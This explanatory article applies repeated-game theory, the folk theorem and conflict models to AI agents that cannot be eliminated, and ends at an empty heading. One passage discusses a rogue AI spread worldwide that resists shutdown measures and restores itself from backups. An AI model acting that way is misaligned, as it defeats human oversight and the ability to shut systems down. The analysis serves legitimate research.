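# Infinitely repeated games between AI agents that cannot be eliminated

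## The repeated game and the assumption that no player can be removed

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a repeated game is one that the same players play again and again. In one thought experiment about artificial intelligence, the players are AI agents that keep playing forever and can hurt but never destroy one another. The question is whether they would settle into cooperation or could end up hurting one another endlessly.

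Almost nobody has written specifically about indestructible AI agents. The arguments come mostly from general theories of repeated games and conflict, which were usually developed with firms, states, animals or people in mind. These results apply to AI agents only to the extent that the agents fit the models.

### One round and many

The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The standard version in this report has the following payoffs, with the row player's listed first.

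| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defection is the better choice whatever the other player does, since it earns 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. Both players can work this out, so both defect and get 1 each, although mutual cooperation would have given them 3 each. Theorists often also require that taking turns at exploiting each other not yield more than steady cooperation, as *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of laboratory experiments, mentions. The standard game meets this requirement because turn-taking averages 2.5 each.

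When the same two players repeat this round, called the stage game, each has to consider how the other will react, and the fear of losing future cooperation can outweigh the gain from defecting today. This deterrent fails if both players know which round is the last. In the last round of a 100-round game, neither has future cooperation to lose, so both defect. What they do in round 99 then cannot affect round 100, so they defect in round 99 as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) note in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that with a fixed finite horizon, defection in every round is the only equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. An endless game has no last round, so this backward reasoning cannot start.

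Endless payoffs raise a difficulty of their own: their plain sum is usually infinite. Theorists therefore shrink later payoffs by a discount factor, written δ, which is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. At δ = 0.9 a payoff ten rounds away counts for about 35 per cent of the same payoff today. At δ = 0.5 it counts for about a tenth of one per cent. A player's average discounted payoff is then

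(1 − δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …),

where u₁ is the payoff in round 1, u₂ the payoff in round 2, and so on. The factor (1 − δ) brings the total back to the scale of a single round, so a player who gets 3 in every round has an average of exactly 3. One who takes 5 in the first round and gets 1 in every later round averages 5(1 − δ) + δ, or 1.4 when δ is 0.9.

*Repeated Games*, by Leyton-Brown and Wright, gives two interpretations of the discount factor δ. In the first, the player cares more about the near future than the distant future. In the second, the player cares about all rounds equally, but after each round the game continues only with probability δ. The analysis is the same for both. Experimenters use the second interpretation because they cannot keep people in a laboratory forever. They tell subjects the probability of another round and use a random draw to decide whether the game continues,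 so a δ of 0.9 gives games that last ten rounds on average.

### Strategies, equilibria and what the players observe

A strategy in a repeated game specifies an action for every possible history of play. Two simple strategies recur throughout the literature. Under grim trigger, a player cooperates until anyone defects and then defects forever. Under tit-for-tat, a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last observed action. If an opponent defects only in round 5, a grim-trigger player defects from round 6 onwards, while a tit-for-tat player defects in round 6 and cooperates again in round 7.

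A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. In the standard game, two players who always defect are in Nash equilibrium, because either would get 0 instead of 1 in any round where it cooperated. This is true no matter how patient they are, so endless repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

Nash equilibrium requires only that no player gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. A Nash equilibrium can therefore depend on threats of punishment that players would not carry out. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring that no player gain by deviating alone after any history, including histories that would never occur if every player followed its strategy.

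Two patient players who both use tit-for-tat are in Nash equilibrium in the standard game and cooperate for ever, but *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) notes that the pair is not subgame-perfect. Suppose one player defects once, against the rule. The other is supposed to retaliate, after which each copies the other's last move and they take turns exploiting each other. The retaliator's payoffs run 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, a discounted average of 5/(1 + δ), which is about 2.63 when δ is 0.9. It would get 3 in every round by overlooking the defection, so it would rather not retaliate. A pair of grim-trigger players is subgame-perfect if δ is high enough (one half suffices in the standard game). Once the trigger has gone off, each expects the other to defect for ever, and defecting is the best reply to that.

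A player's minmax payoff is the most it can secure when all the others try to hold its payoff down. In the standard game, the worst an opponent can do is defect, and the best reply is to defect too, so the minmax payoff is 1. No equilibrium can give a player less than this on average, because the player could do better by playing its best reply in every round.

All of this supposes that players know what the others have done. Theorists call what players observe of past actions monitoring, and Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, a set of lectures at MIT, distinguishes three kinds:

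- Perfect monitoring: every player sees every action, as when two players of the standard game learn after each round exactly what the other chose.
- Public monitoring: all players see the same signal, which may be noisy. Firms that each choose how much to produce may see only the market price, which also moves with random changes in demand.
- Private monitoring: each player may see a different signal. A firm that knows only its own sales cannot tell whether a bad month came from a rival's secret price cut or from weak demand.

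### The folk theorem

The central result about such games is the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. It is a family of theorems showing that sufficiently patient players can sustain in equilibrium any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than its minmax payoff. Payoffs are feasible if the players can reach them on average by some mixture of the stage game's outcomes.

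Many patterns of play qualify in the standard game. The players can cooperate in every round, for 3 each, or cooperate in odd rounds and defect in even ones, for an average of about 2 each. They can also both cooperate in odd rounds, with one exploiting the other in even rounds. The exploiter then averages roughly 4 and the victim roughly 1.5, which the victim accepts because it would get only 1 if the arrangement broke down.

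In every version of the theorem, the players follow some path of play, and if one of them deviates, the others punish that player by enough to cancel the gain. The versions differ in the form of the punishment and in whether the punishers would actually carry it out. In the classical version, the others hold the deviator to its minmax payoff forever. This is enough for a Nash equilibrium, but punishing may also hurt the punishers, so they may have no reason to go through with it once a deviation has happened.

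*A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) uses a milder penalty. After any deviation, all players permanently switch to an equilibrium of the single-round game. Each player is already making its best reply there, so none needs a further incentive to punish. Friedman explicitly discussed only Nash equilibria, but Fudenberg and Maskin point out that the strategies are also subgame-perfect. The method sustains only payoffs that are better for every player than the single-round equilibrium.

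Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and also Ariel Rubinstein, proved a subgame-perfect version of the folk theorem that covers payoffs down to the minmax level, for players who do not discount the future. In their construction, the punishment lasts only long enough to wipe out the deviator's gain. Anyone who fails to take part is punished next, as is anyone who fails to punish them, and so on without limit. Some games need a longer punishment at each step. This works when δ is exactly 1, but when players discount, the later periods of a long punishment count for almost nothing, so the threat of it can fail to deter them.

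For games with discounting, Fudenberg and Maskin proved the full result for two players. In their proof, both players minmax each other for a fixed number of rounds after any deviation and then return to the original path, and the count restarts if either breaks off early. With three or more players, it may be impossible for all of them to minmax one another at once, so the proof relies on giving the punishers slightly more afterwards. This requires that players' payoffs can vary independently, and the theorem can fail when they cannot. In one of their examples, three players always receive identical payoffs, so nobody can reward the punishers without also rewarding the player who deviated. No subgame-perfect equilibrium of that game has an average payoff below 1/4, although the minmax payoff is 0.

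In the standard game, Friedman's version and the 1986 version differ little, because mutual defection gives each player exactly the minmax payoff and no equilibrium can give less. Other stage games contain harsher actions, which can put the minmax payoff well below what players would get by repeating the single-round equilibrium. In those games, the 1986 theorem shows that some equilibria leave every player worse off than that repetition would.

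### What indestructibility means

An indestructible agent is a player that others can inflict losses on, but that no sequence of attacks can remove from the game or permanently stop from acting and retaliating. The losses may be large and may recur in every round. An attack can shut an agent down temporarily, and a model can count this as part of that round's loss. The thought experiment also assumes that the agents cannot get out of one another's reach.

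Textbook models already assume that no player can be removed, though textbooks seldom discuss the assumption at length. In Wolitzky's baseline, a fixed set of players repeats a fixed game, with no built-in link between one period and the next. If one agent could destroy another, a successful first strike would leave the victim unable to retaliate, and every equilibrium that improves on mutual defection depends on the threat of retaliation. Analysing that possibility would require a different model, such as a stochastic game, in which what happens in one round can change the next.

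People imagine that AI agents cannot be removed because software does not depend on any particular body. Hinton (2023) writes in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* that digital computers can run exactly the same model on different machines, which "makes the model immortal". In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown reports the same idea from a conference talk, that a digital intelligence does not die with its hardware because other hardware that can run the same instructions will bring it back.

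The assumption that a player cannot be removed is more plausible for an AI that has spread across many computers. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered three ways of stopping an AI that had spread across the globe: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the Internet, and specialised AI programs built to hunt it down. Vermeer found none of them likely to be reliable. Covering even a tenth of the Earth's land with strong pulses would take about 150 detonations, and the AI might then restore itself from backups.

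An AI system is hard to remove, but not impossible, because it needs chips and electricity, and an opponent can cut off or destroy both. Vermeer's study deliberately left out local measures such as cutting the power to data centres. The immortality Hinton describes also depends on someone finding a machine to run the model on. A backup that nobody runs takes no actions, so an agent whose rivals controlled all the suitable hardware would be out of the game even if every file survived. Strict indestructibility is an idealisation, useful for isolating what follows when no player can win by eliminating another.

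An agent that cannot be removed is not necessarily patient. The discount factor can represent how much an agent values future payoffs or how likely the game is to continue. Frechette and Yuksel (2016) separate the two in the laboratory, testing whether people respond differently to shrinking payoffs and to a chance that the game will stop. When both are present, the effective discount factor is their product, so an agent that weights the next round at 0.6 and has a 0.9 chance of reaching it behaves as if δ were 0.54. If the agent cannot be removed and the game never stops, the 0.9 rises to 1 but the 0.6 does not change, so δ rises only to 0.6. A mortal player with a good chance of surviving each round could therefore be more patient than an agent that is certain to exist in a million years but gives that future no weight when it acts today.

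Agents that cannot be eliminated are still fully exposed to losses. If nothing could hurt them, the folk theorem's threats of punishment would not deter them. In one respect they are more exposed than agents that can be eliminated, because elimination would end a run of losses.

There are three views about what such agents would do. The most hopeful is that they will cooperate, since none can win by eliminating the others and each has an endless future of cooperation to lose. A darker view is that they can get stuck in chronic punishment, in which they keep harming one another in equilibrium even though nobody has deviated, because any agent that stopped would end up worse off. The sceptical view is that the folk theorem allows both outcomes and so does not predict which one the agents would reach.

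## The case that indestructible agents will cooperate

The case that indestructible agents will cooperate combines an argument about patience with an argument about elimination. It depends heavily on the second, because in models where the winner of a fight can eliminate the loser, patience makes war more attractive.

### How patient grim-trigger players must be

Suppose two players of the standard game both use grim trigger. A player that keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round. One that defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which averages 5(1 − δ) + δ, so cooperating is at least as good when

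3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ,

which simplifies to δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The top of the fraction is what a player gains by exploiting a cooperator for one round. The bottom is the fall from exploiting a cooperator to mutual defection. Waiting for a better moment to defect does not help, since the rest of an endless game looks the same from every round in which nobody has yet defected.

This threshold is modest. Even a player with a δ of 0.5, who gives each round half the weight of the one before, has no reason to defect. At δ = 0.3, however, a defector averages 3.8, so grim trigger does not deter it. A higher payoff for defecting alone raises the threshold. If a lone defector got 6 instead of 5, the threshold would be (6 − 3)/(6 − 1) = 0.6.

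Theorists use the political scientist Robert Axelrod's phrase "the shadow of the future" for the influence of expected future rounds on present choices. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó found through laboratory experiments that people respond to it too.

The agents also don't have to know exactly how patient they are. Grim trigger is an equilibrium of the standard game at any δ above one half, so two agents can adopt it knowing only that each has a δ in that range. Hörner, Solan and Takahashi (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, asked what still holds if a single set of strategies must remain an equilibrium at all sufficiently high discount factors. With perfect monitoring, a version of the folk theorem holds with an adjusted definition of the minmax payoff. With noisy public signals, the requirement is far more restrictive.

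Permanent defection is also a harsher penalty than patient agents need. Suppose both players respond to a defection by defecting for a fixed number of rounds and then cooperating again. The defector gains 2 at once and loses 2 in each round of punishment. One round is never enough, because the later loss counts for less than the immediate gain. Two rounds are enough if δ + δ² is at least 1, which requires δ to be about 0.62 or more.

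Norman (2018), in *Inefficient Stage Nash is not Stable*, gives a theoretical reason to prefer forgiving strategies of this kind. The paper applies strategic stability, a strict test that rules out equilibria that small changes in the players' strategies would upset. For two players with almost unlimited patience, strategies that can end in permanent mutual defection fail the test, while some strategies resembling "perfect tit-for-tat" pass. In perfect tit-for-tat, if one player defects alone, both defect for one round and then cooperate again.

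This result supports the case for cooperation by counting against a pair of agents that always defect, but it counts equally against grim trigger, whose threat is permanent mutual defection. Strategic stability is also a theoretical standard for judging equilibria, and agents that learn by trial and error might settle into an equilibrium that fails it.

### When the winner removes the loser

Every one of these threats needs a victim that is still there to carry it out. A worked example shows what happens otherwise.

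Two agents share a resource that yields 10 a round. Neither trusts the other, so each spends 1 a round on weapons, which leaves them with 4 each if they don't fight. Either agent can start a fight, and each has an even chance of winning. Fighting destroys another 2 of that round's yield, so the winner gets 6 and the loser gets nothing. If the winner also eliminates the loser, it collects the full 10 in every later round because it no longer needs weapons.

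Before the fight, each agent expects an average discounted payoff of

½ × [6(1 − δ) + 10δ] = 3 + 2δ,

which is more than the 4 from armed peace whenever δ exceeds 0.5. The fight costs each agent 1 in expectation in the round when it happens (3 instead of 4), and brings it 1 in expectation in every round afterwards (5 instead of 4). An impatient agent keeps the peace because the cost comes first, while a patient one fights.

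Bribes cannot restore peace, because at δ = 0.9 each agent expects 4.8 from fighting, a total of 9.6, while armed peace produces only 8 a round for them to divide. However they split it, at least one of them would rather fight.

Games of survival are one mathematical model of elimination. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Game of survival*, they descend from the gambler's ruin problem, in which two gamblers bet against each other until one has nothing left. If the bets are fair and the gamblers start with 3 and 7 coins, the poorer one goes broke with probability 0.7. Each coin a gambler loses also makes ruin more likely. An indestructible agent is like a gambler with unlimited credit.

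Kohlberg (1974), in *Repeated Games with Absorbing States*, studied games with "absorbing" payoffs, which stay fixed forever once the players reach them. Elimination has this form, since the loser cannot respond to anything the winner does afterwards. Kohlberg's games are zero-sum (one player's gain is always the other's loss), so the players have nothing to gain by cooperating. *Repeated two-player games with ruin* (Rubinstein and Rosenthal, 1984) studies repeated games in which a player can be ruined.

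*Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000) shows that two sides can go to war even when both understand the situation perfectly and could settle peacefully. Peace lets them share what is available today, but each gives up the chance of a permanent advantage. If doing better than an opponent today leads to doing better tomorrow, the rewards of winning compound, and war becomes more likely the more patient the two sides are.

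### McBride and Skaperdas on war and patience

McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, developed this argument for a game with no fixed end and tested it on people. In their model, two agents compete for a prize in every period. They cannot sign a binding contract to disarm, so both always pay for arms. One agent offers the other a share of the prize. If the other refuses, they fight. The fight destroys part of that period's prize, and the winner takes every later prize and no longer needs arms.

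Write D for the value that a fight destroys and E for what the two agents together spend on arms in each period. A fight costs the pair D once and saves them E in every later period, a saving worth Eδ/(1 − δ) today. No peaceful division can satisfy both agents when the saving is larger than the loss, which happens when

δ > D/(D + E).

In the worked example, D and E are both 2, so the threshold is 0.5. War becomes worthwhile at a lower level of patience when it destroys little or when arms cost a lot. Each side's probability of winning does not appear in the formula because the size of the peaceful offer adjusts to it.

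Matters get worse when agents can choose how much to arm, because patient agents also arm more heavily. The prize includes all its future instalments, which are worth more to a patient agent. If a fight destroys half of a period's prize, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubles the equilibrium spending on arms.

This does not contradict the folk theorem, because McBride and Skaperdas assume that agents' actions depend only on whether a fight has already eliminated one of them. That assumption excludes strategies such as grim trigger that respond to past behaviour. They defend it by arguing that an eliminated loser could not carry out such a strategy anyway. In their earlier working paper, *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (2009), they are more cautious, allowing that peaceful equilibria built on threats might exist alongside the warlike one in some settings of this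 kind. In that case, greater patience would not clearly favour either.

The experiment paired 72 UCLA students anonymously at computers. The instructions did not mention war. Each pair had 100 points to allocate per round, and each student chose "split" or "flip". If both chose to split, each got 20 points in every round, which was half of the 100 points minus a fee of 30. If either chose to flip, a virtual coin toss picked a winner, who got 40 points in the first round and 100 in every later one. The loser lost 30 points in the first round and got nothing afterwards. The students knew the probability that the match would continue after each round, which was 0, 0.5 or 0.75. With these numbers D is 30 and E is 60, so to maximize their expected score, students should flip once the probability exceeds one third.

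| Probability of another round | Expected points each if both split | Expected points each after a flip | Choices to flip | Pairs in which both split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

The students made 384 choices at each probability. In all three sessions, they flipped more often in longer matches than in one-round matches, whether the probabilities rose or fell during the session. Of the 72 students, 39 flipped more often at both 0.5 and 0.75 than at 0, as predicted. The difference between 63 and 66 per cent is small enough to be due to chance, even though the expected advantage of flipping grew from 15 points to 75. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that some students disliked the risk.

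The experiment is good evidence that people see why a final victory is worth more in a longer game. It is weaker evidence about threats, because each student made one choice per match and that choice governed all the later rounds. Nobody could retaliate, even after a peaceful start.

### When the loser comes back

Suppose the worked example is the same except that the loser of a fight returns at full strength in the next round and armed peace resumes. The loser still gets nothing in the round of the fight. Each agent expects 3 in that round and gets 4 in every later round, an average of 3(1 − δ) + 4δ, or 3 + δ. This is below the 4 from armed peace for every δ less than 1. War is never better, however patient the agents are, because each fight lowers an agent's expected payoff by 1 in that round and brings no later gain.

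The table below sets this beside the earlier calculations.

| δ | Defecting against grim trigger (cooperating pays 3) | Fighting when the loser is eliminated (peace pays 4) | Fighting when the loser returns next round (peace pays 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 3.9 |

McBride and Skaperdas make the same point about their own model before they introduce elimination. If each period repeated the last, the two agents would never have an incentive to fight, provided they could communicate without cost and divide the prize. The same change would reverse the incentives in their experiment. If losers had gone back to splitting from the second round, a flip would have been worth 25 expected points instead of 55 at a probability of 0.5, and 65 instead of 155 at 0.75. Splitting would have earned 15 points more than flipping at every probability.

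Their two provisos leave some room for conflict. Agents that cannot communicate may fail to find a division both would accept, and some prizes, such as sole control of a system, are hard to divide. The students' behaviour also suggests caution, because removing the rational motive for fighting greatly reduced it but did not end it. In single-round matches, a coin toss brought no later advantage and lost students 15 points on average, yet they still chose to flip 27 per cent of the time. Since either student could force the toss, only about half the pairs stayed peaceful.

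Indestructibility also lets agents do better than armed peace, which wastes 2 a round on weapons. If both agents in the worked example disarmed, they would get 5 each. But one might secretly arm and attack. Suppose the attacker spends 1 on weapons, destroys 2 and takes the remaining 7.

If the attack eliminates the victim, the attacker then gets 10 a round forever, for an average of 7 + 3δ. This is more than 5 at any δ, so disarmament is unsafe however patient the agents are. If the victim instead returns in the next round, arms itself and never trusts the attacker again, the attacker gets 4 a round from then on. Its average is then 7(1 − δ) + 4δ, or 7 − 3δ, so it gains nothing by attacking if δ is at least two thirds. The threat works like grim trigger, with armed peace replacing mutual defection.

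The optimistic argument is strongest when a beaten agent returns at full strength, because patience then makes attacks less worthwhile and can support disarmament without outside enforcement. If agents can eliminate each other, patience instead increases both the motive to attack and spending on arms.

In *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict*, Lacomba, Lagos and van Winden (2014) report laboratory behaviour that fits this picture fairly well. Their players divided resources between producing goods and fighting over them. When players interacted repeatedly, they put much less effort into fighting, because some groups learned to avoid it altogether. However, peace often came only after substantial conflict, and players first had to make themselves vulnerable and pass up the chance to take a defeated opponent's resources. Patience and a surviving opponent made peace possible in these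 groups, but other groups went on fighting.

### Advantages that outlast a defeat

The main objection is that elimination is only the extreme case of a lasting advantage. A beaten agent may survive but remain poorer or weaker for a long time, and that alone can give patient agents a reason to fight.

Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, found this effect in a model where neither agent can be eliminated. Two agents divide their resources between production and arms, and the better-armed agent gets the larger share of what they produce together. There are two periods, and an agent's resources in the second are proportional to its payoff in the first, so winning a larger share early makes it richer later. The outcome is less efficient when the agents value the future more or when resources can grow faster between the periods.

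With only two periods, the model leaves little room for the retaliation that the folk theorem depends on. It also gives the agents no peaceful way to benefit from each other beyond their joint production. *Exchange, raiding, and the shadow of the future* (Hausken, 2008) presents a related two-period model in which each agent produces a different good and can trade, raid or defend. Patience has the opposite effect in that model, where first-period raiding falls relative to second-period raiding as the future becomes more important.

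Part of the explanation could be that, in Hausken's model, an agent's later resources depend on what it produced, so every unit it spends on raiding or defence slows its own growth. However, Hausken reports similar results when later resources depend on everything an agent consumed, including what it seized. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2022) found that larger gains from trade can reduce arming between states, depending on how destructive war is, how much the states value the future and how evenly resources are distributed at the start. Agents that can trade with each other may therefore stay at peace in situations where agents that only compete would not.

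Trade does not remove the objection, though, and two papers by McBride and Skaperdas give it further support. *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries* (2005) extends their results to wars in which a side drops out only after losing a series of battles. An appendix to the 2009 paper considers a milder case, where a new challenger may take one long-lived party to court in each period. Winning improves the long-lived party's chances against later challengers and losing worsens them, but neither removes it from the game. Greater patience still widens the range of conditions in which it prefers a trial to a settlement. McBride and Skaperdas add, without giving the proof, that this remains true if a later victory can restore a position lost earlier.

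That last remark points to two kinds of recovery. In the worked example, the loser recovers automatically when the next round begins, but in the court model the loser recovers only by winning another contest, so contests keep their lasting value. An ordinary repeated game assumes automatic recovery, since every round offers the same actions and payoffs whatever happened before. The folk theorem therefore depends on the same assumption that is disputed in the objection.

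The worked example can show how fast automatic recovery has to be. Suppose the winner of a fight takes the full 10 for k rounds, after which the loser recovers completely and armed peace resumes. Compared with unbroken peace, each agent expects to lose 1 in the round of the fight and to gain 1 in each of the next k rounds. The total, discounted to the present, is

−1 + δ + δ² + … + δᵏ.

If the advantage lasts one round, this is negative for every δ below 1, so war is never worthwhile. If it lasts two rounds, war is worthwhile once δ exceeds about 0.62. Longer advantages lower the threshold towards 0.5, its value when the loser is eliminated. Indestructibility therefore supports cooperation only if agents can recover what they lose, and in this example they must recover almost immediately.

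Agents take longer to recover from more destructive fights. If the fight left both agents with nothing in that round, each would lose 4, and even an extremely patient agent would need more than four rounds of advantage to make up for it.

The loser most needs to recover its ability to threaten the winner. In the worked example, the expected gain from victory comes entirely from not having to buy weapons while the loser is helpless. If both agents had to stay fully armed after the fight, they would have 8 a round between them, as before. Even if the winner took most of it, each agent would expect 4 a round before knowing who would win, and the fight would be a pure loss. Agents therefore have much less reason to start a war if the loser would stay dangerous, although a rival confident of winning might still attack. This protection can weaken if the loser has fewer resources, because it can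 then buy fewer weapons.

How well the assumption of full recovery fits AI agents would depend largely on what a fight destroys or transfers. An agent that loses some running copies of its software might restore them from backups within a round, which is close to full recovery. An agent that loses its chips and power supply to a rival may survive on other machines and remain able to retaliate, and so still count as indestructible, but the rival could use the captured hardware to prepare for the next fight.

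## The case that they can be locked in mutual punishment

If an agent recovers from every defeat, its rivals can hurt it again in every round. On the pessimistic view, a group of such agents can settle into chronic mutual punishment, where all of them suffer and none can do better by stopping alone. A toy example about thermostats shows how little this requires, and a model of war shows that it can persist even when the two sides are free to negotiate a permanent settlement.

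### A hundred prisoners and a thermostat

Jessica Taylor published the thermostat game in 2023 as part of a short fictional dialogue about punishment. One speaker proposes that, if people succeed in building advanced AI with the right goals, they should punish those who seriously reduced the chance of a good outcome. The other uses the game to argue that punishment is a bad idea. A hundred simulated prisoners sit in cages, each with a dial that runs from 30 to 100 degrees Celsius. The temperature everywhere is the average of the dials, and each prisoner's payoff in a round is minus that temperature. The prisoners' bodies repair themselves, so the heat never kills them and they are indestructible agents in the sense used here.

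In a single round every prisoner should choose 30. Turning one dial down always cools the room a little, whatever the others do, and nobody benefits from the heat. The game therefore lacks even the temptation that makes the prisoner's dilemma difficult. Yet when the prisoners play it endlessly, the following rule can keep all of them at 99:

- The required setting in the first round is 99.
- If anyone sets a dial below the required setting, the required setting in the next round is 100.
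- Otherwise the required setting in the next round is 99.

Suppose everyone follows the rule and one prisoner considers turning its dial down to 30 for a round. The average falls from 99 to 98.31, a gain of 0.69. In the next round everyone sets 100 instead of 99, a loss of 1, and after that the room returns to 99. The prisoner doesn't benefit from deviating if the later loss, weighted by δ, is at least as large as the gain, which requires δ to be at least 0.69.

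It is less obvious that the prisoners would carry out the punishment, since it hurts them too. In a round when everyone else sets 100, a prisoner who sets 30 brings the average down to 99.3 and gains 0.70. But this also breaks the rule, so the next round is at 100 again instead of 99, and the prisoner loses 1. Obeying is at least as good if δ is 0.70 or more. In a discounted game it is enough to check deviations that last one round, so the rule is a subgame-perfect equilibrium for any such δ.

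Deviating permanently doesn't help either. A prisoner who sets 30 in every round gets 98.31 degrees in the first round and 99.3 in every later one. At δ = 0.9, the discounted average is 99.2 degrees, slightly hotter than obeying.

The prisoners punish because one round at 100 brings the temperature back to 99. *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”*, a later post that retells the game, instead has everyone set 100 for ever after any deviation. That version is a Nash equilibrium, because no prisoner wants to deviate first, but it isn't subgame perfect. Once the room is permanently at 100, a prisoner can make every round 0.70 degrees cooler by turning its dial down, without risking anything worse. Taylor's one-round punishment fixes this problem, although a reader who spotted it argued in the comments that punishing the non-punishers could not, since a prisoner can always secure 99.3.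 A prisoner who joins in the punishment expects an average of 100 − δ, which is cooler than 99.3 when δ is above 0.70.

*On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) described strategies of this kind in general terms, including punishments for departing from a punishment. *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2010), a blog post, quotes an earlier article in which Abreu compared the best two-phase punishments for colluding firms to a stick and a carrot. Here the stick is a round at 100 degrees and the carrot is 99 degrees.

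Milder versions of the trap need less patience. If the rule normally requires a setting of x, a prisoner who refuses to punish still gains 0.70 but loses 100 − x in the next round, so the rule holds when δ is at least 0.70/(100 − x). At 90 degrees, a δ of 0.07 is enough. The prisoners need more patience at 99 because punishment can raise the temperature by only one degree.

None of this explains how the prisoners would arrive at 99. Another commenter on the retelling simulated agents that chose among four strategies: always 30, always 100, Taylor's rule, and random settings. At each step an agent kept its strategy with probability 7/8 and otherwise picked again, favouring strategies that had earned more. In all ten runs, every agent ended at 30 within 10,000 steps. But the agents began with randomly chosen strategies, so the simulation shows that these learners did not fall into the trap,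 but doesn't show how quickly they would get out of it. Subgame perfection is also limited because it only covers deviations by one prisoner at a time, and ignores prisoners who rebel together or renegotiate the rule.

### Why two prisoners suffer less

With only two prisoners and the same dials, the trap is much milder. Either prisoner can keep the temperature at or below 65 in every round by setting 30, because the average is 65 even if the other sets 100. No equilibrium can therefore be hotter than 65 on average.

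With n prisoners, if one sets 30 while the others set 100, the temperature is 100 − 70/n degrees, which is that prisoner's minmax payoff expressed as a temperature. A prisoner who refuses to punish lowers the temperature by 70/n degrees for one round, so Taylor's rule works if δ(100 − x) is at least 70/n, where x is the normal setting. The table gives the results for δ = 0.9.

| Prisoners | Hottest the others can make it for one who resists | Hottest normal setting under Taylor's rule |
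|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65.0 | 61.1 |
| 5 | 86.0 | 84.4 |
| 10 | 93.0 | 92.2 |
| 100 | 99.3 | 99.2 |

How severe a punishment can be depends on how low the other players can force a player's payoff. In the thermostat game, this depends on the number of prisoners, because each one controls a hundredth of the temperature in a group of a hundred but half of it in a pair.

A pair can be just as badly off if neither can protect itself. Suppose each prisoner's dial heated only the other's cell. Both setting 100 for ever would then be an equilibrium at any δ, because neither could cool its own cell by turning its dial down. In the standard game, by contrast, a player can always secure 1 by defecting, so no equilibrium is worse for either player than endless mutual defection.

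The worst sustainable outcome for an AI agent therefore depends on what it can still secure for itself under attack. Two agents with good defences can do each other little harm through chronic punishment, even if they are patient and hostile. The danger is much greater for an agent that faces a large coalition or whose rivals can reach everything it values.

### A war that brings only costs

The thermostat game is contrived, and its prisoners cannot bargain. *The Power to Hurt* (Slantchev 2003) showed that two states can also fight when they bargain in every round and know everything about each other. Slantchev deliberately excluded the usual explanations of war, which are private information and promises that a state could not be trusted to keep. In his model, fighting harms the states and brings no direct benefits, both states like peace best, and peace is an equilibrium. Neither state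 can eliminate the other, so the motive for fighting in McBride and Skaperdas's model is also absent.

The two states share a flow of benefits and take turns proposing how to divide it. If the other state accepts, the division becomes permanent and the game ends. If it refuses, the two play one round of a conflict game, in which they can keep the peace or fight, and then the state that refused makes the next proposal. In a peaceful round, each gets its share of the status quo. Any fighting leaves both with less, and the worst outcome gives them zero.

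Suppose two sides, A and B, split a flow of 10 a round. Each gets 5 under the status quo, has a minmax payoff of 1 in the conflict game, and has a δ of 0.95. Slantchev's argument switches between equilibria, a method also used to prove folk theorems, and has three steps.

In one equilibrium, both sides always propose 5–5, accept it, and keep the peace after any refusal. Neither can gain by doing anything else.

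**A bad deal for A.** In another equilibrium, a refusal by A leads to a round of fighting that holds A to 1, while a refusal by B leads to a round of peace in which B gets 5. Refusing is therefore expensive for A and cheap for B, and A has to accept less. Let a be A's share when A makes the proposal, and b its share when B does. B needs to offer A only what A would get by refusing, which is 1 for a round and a from then on:

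b = (1 − δ) + δa.

A has to offer B what B would get by refusing, which is 5 for a round and 10 − b from then on:

10 − a = 5(1 − δ) + δ(10 − b).

Together these give a = (5 + δ)/(1 + δ), or about 3.05 when δ is 0.95. B is willing to fight when the strategy calls for it, even if fighting leaves B with nothing for a round, because A then concedes 6.95, which gives B an average of 6.60. If B refuses to fight or otherwise departs from the strategy, both sides switch to the peaceful equilibrium and B gets only 5. Reversing the roles produces an equilibrium that is as bad for B as this one is for A, and in which A gets about 6.95.

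These two lopsided deals can serve as threats that keep both sides fighting. For a fixed number of rounds, each side makes proposals that the other is sure to reject, and they fight after each rejection. Then they agree on a division that gives each of them more than 3.05. If either player ever deviates, by making a serious offer or refusing to fight, they switch to the equilibrium that is bad for that player.

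Both sides would rather sign the final agreement at once than fight first. But A cannot bring this about alone, because a peace offer from A triggers the 3.05 deal, which A likes even less than the war. B is in the same position, so both keep fighting.

Slantchev suggests that a state might come to hold such expectations if it believes its opponent would read an early peace offer as weakness and demand more. In the model, each side already knows exactly which bad deal would follow, so no such inference is needed.

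### How long the fighting can last

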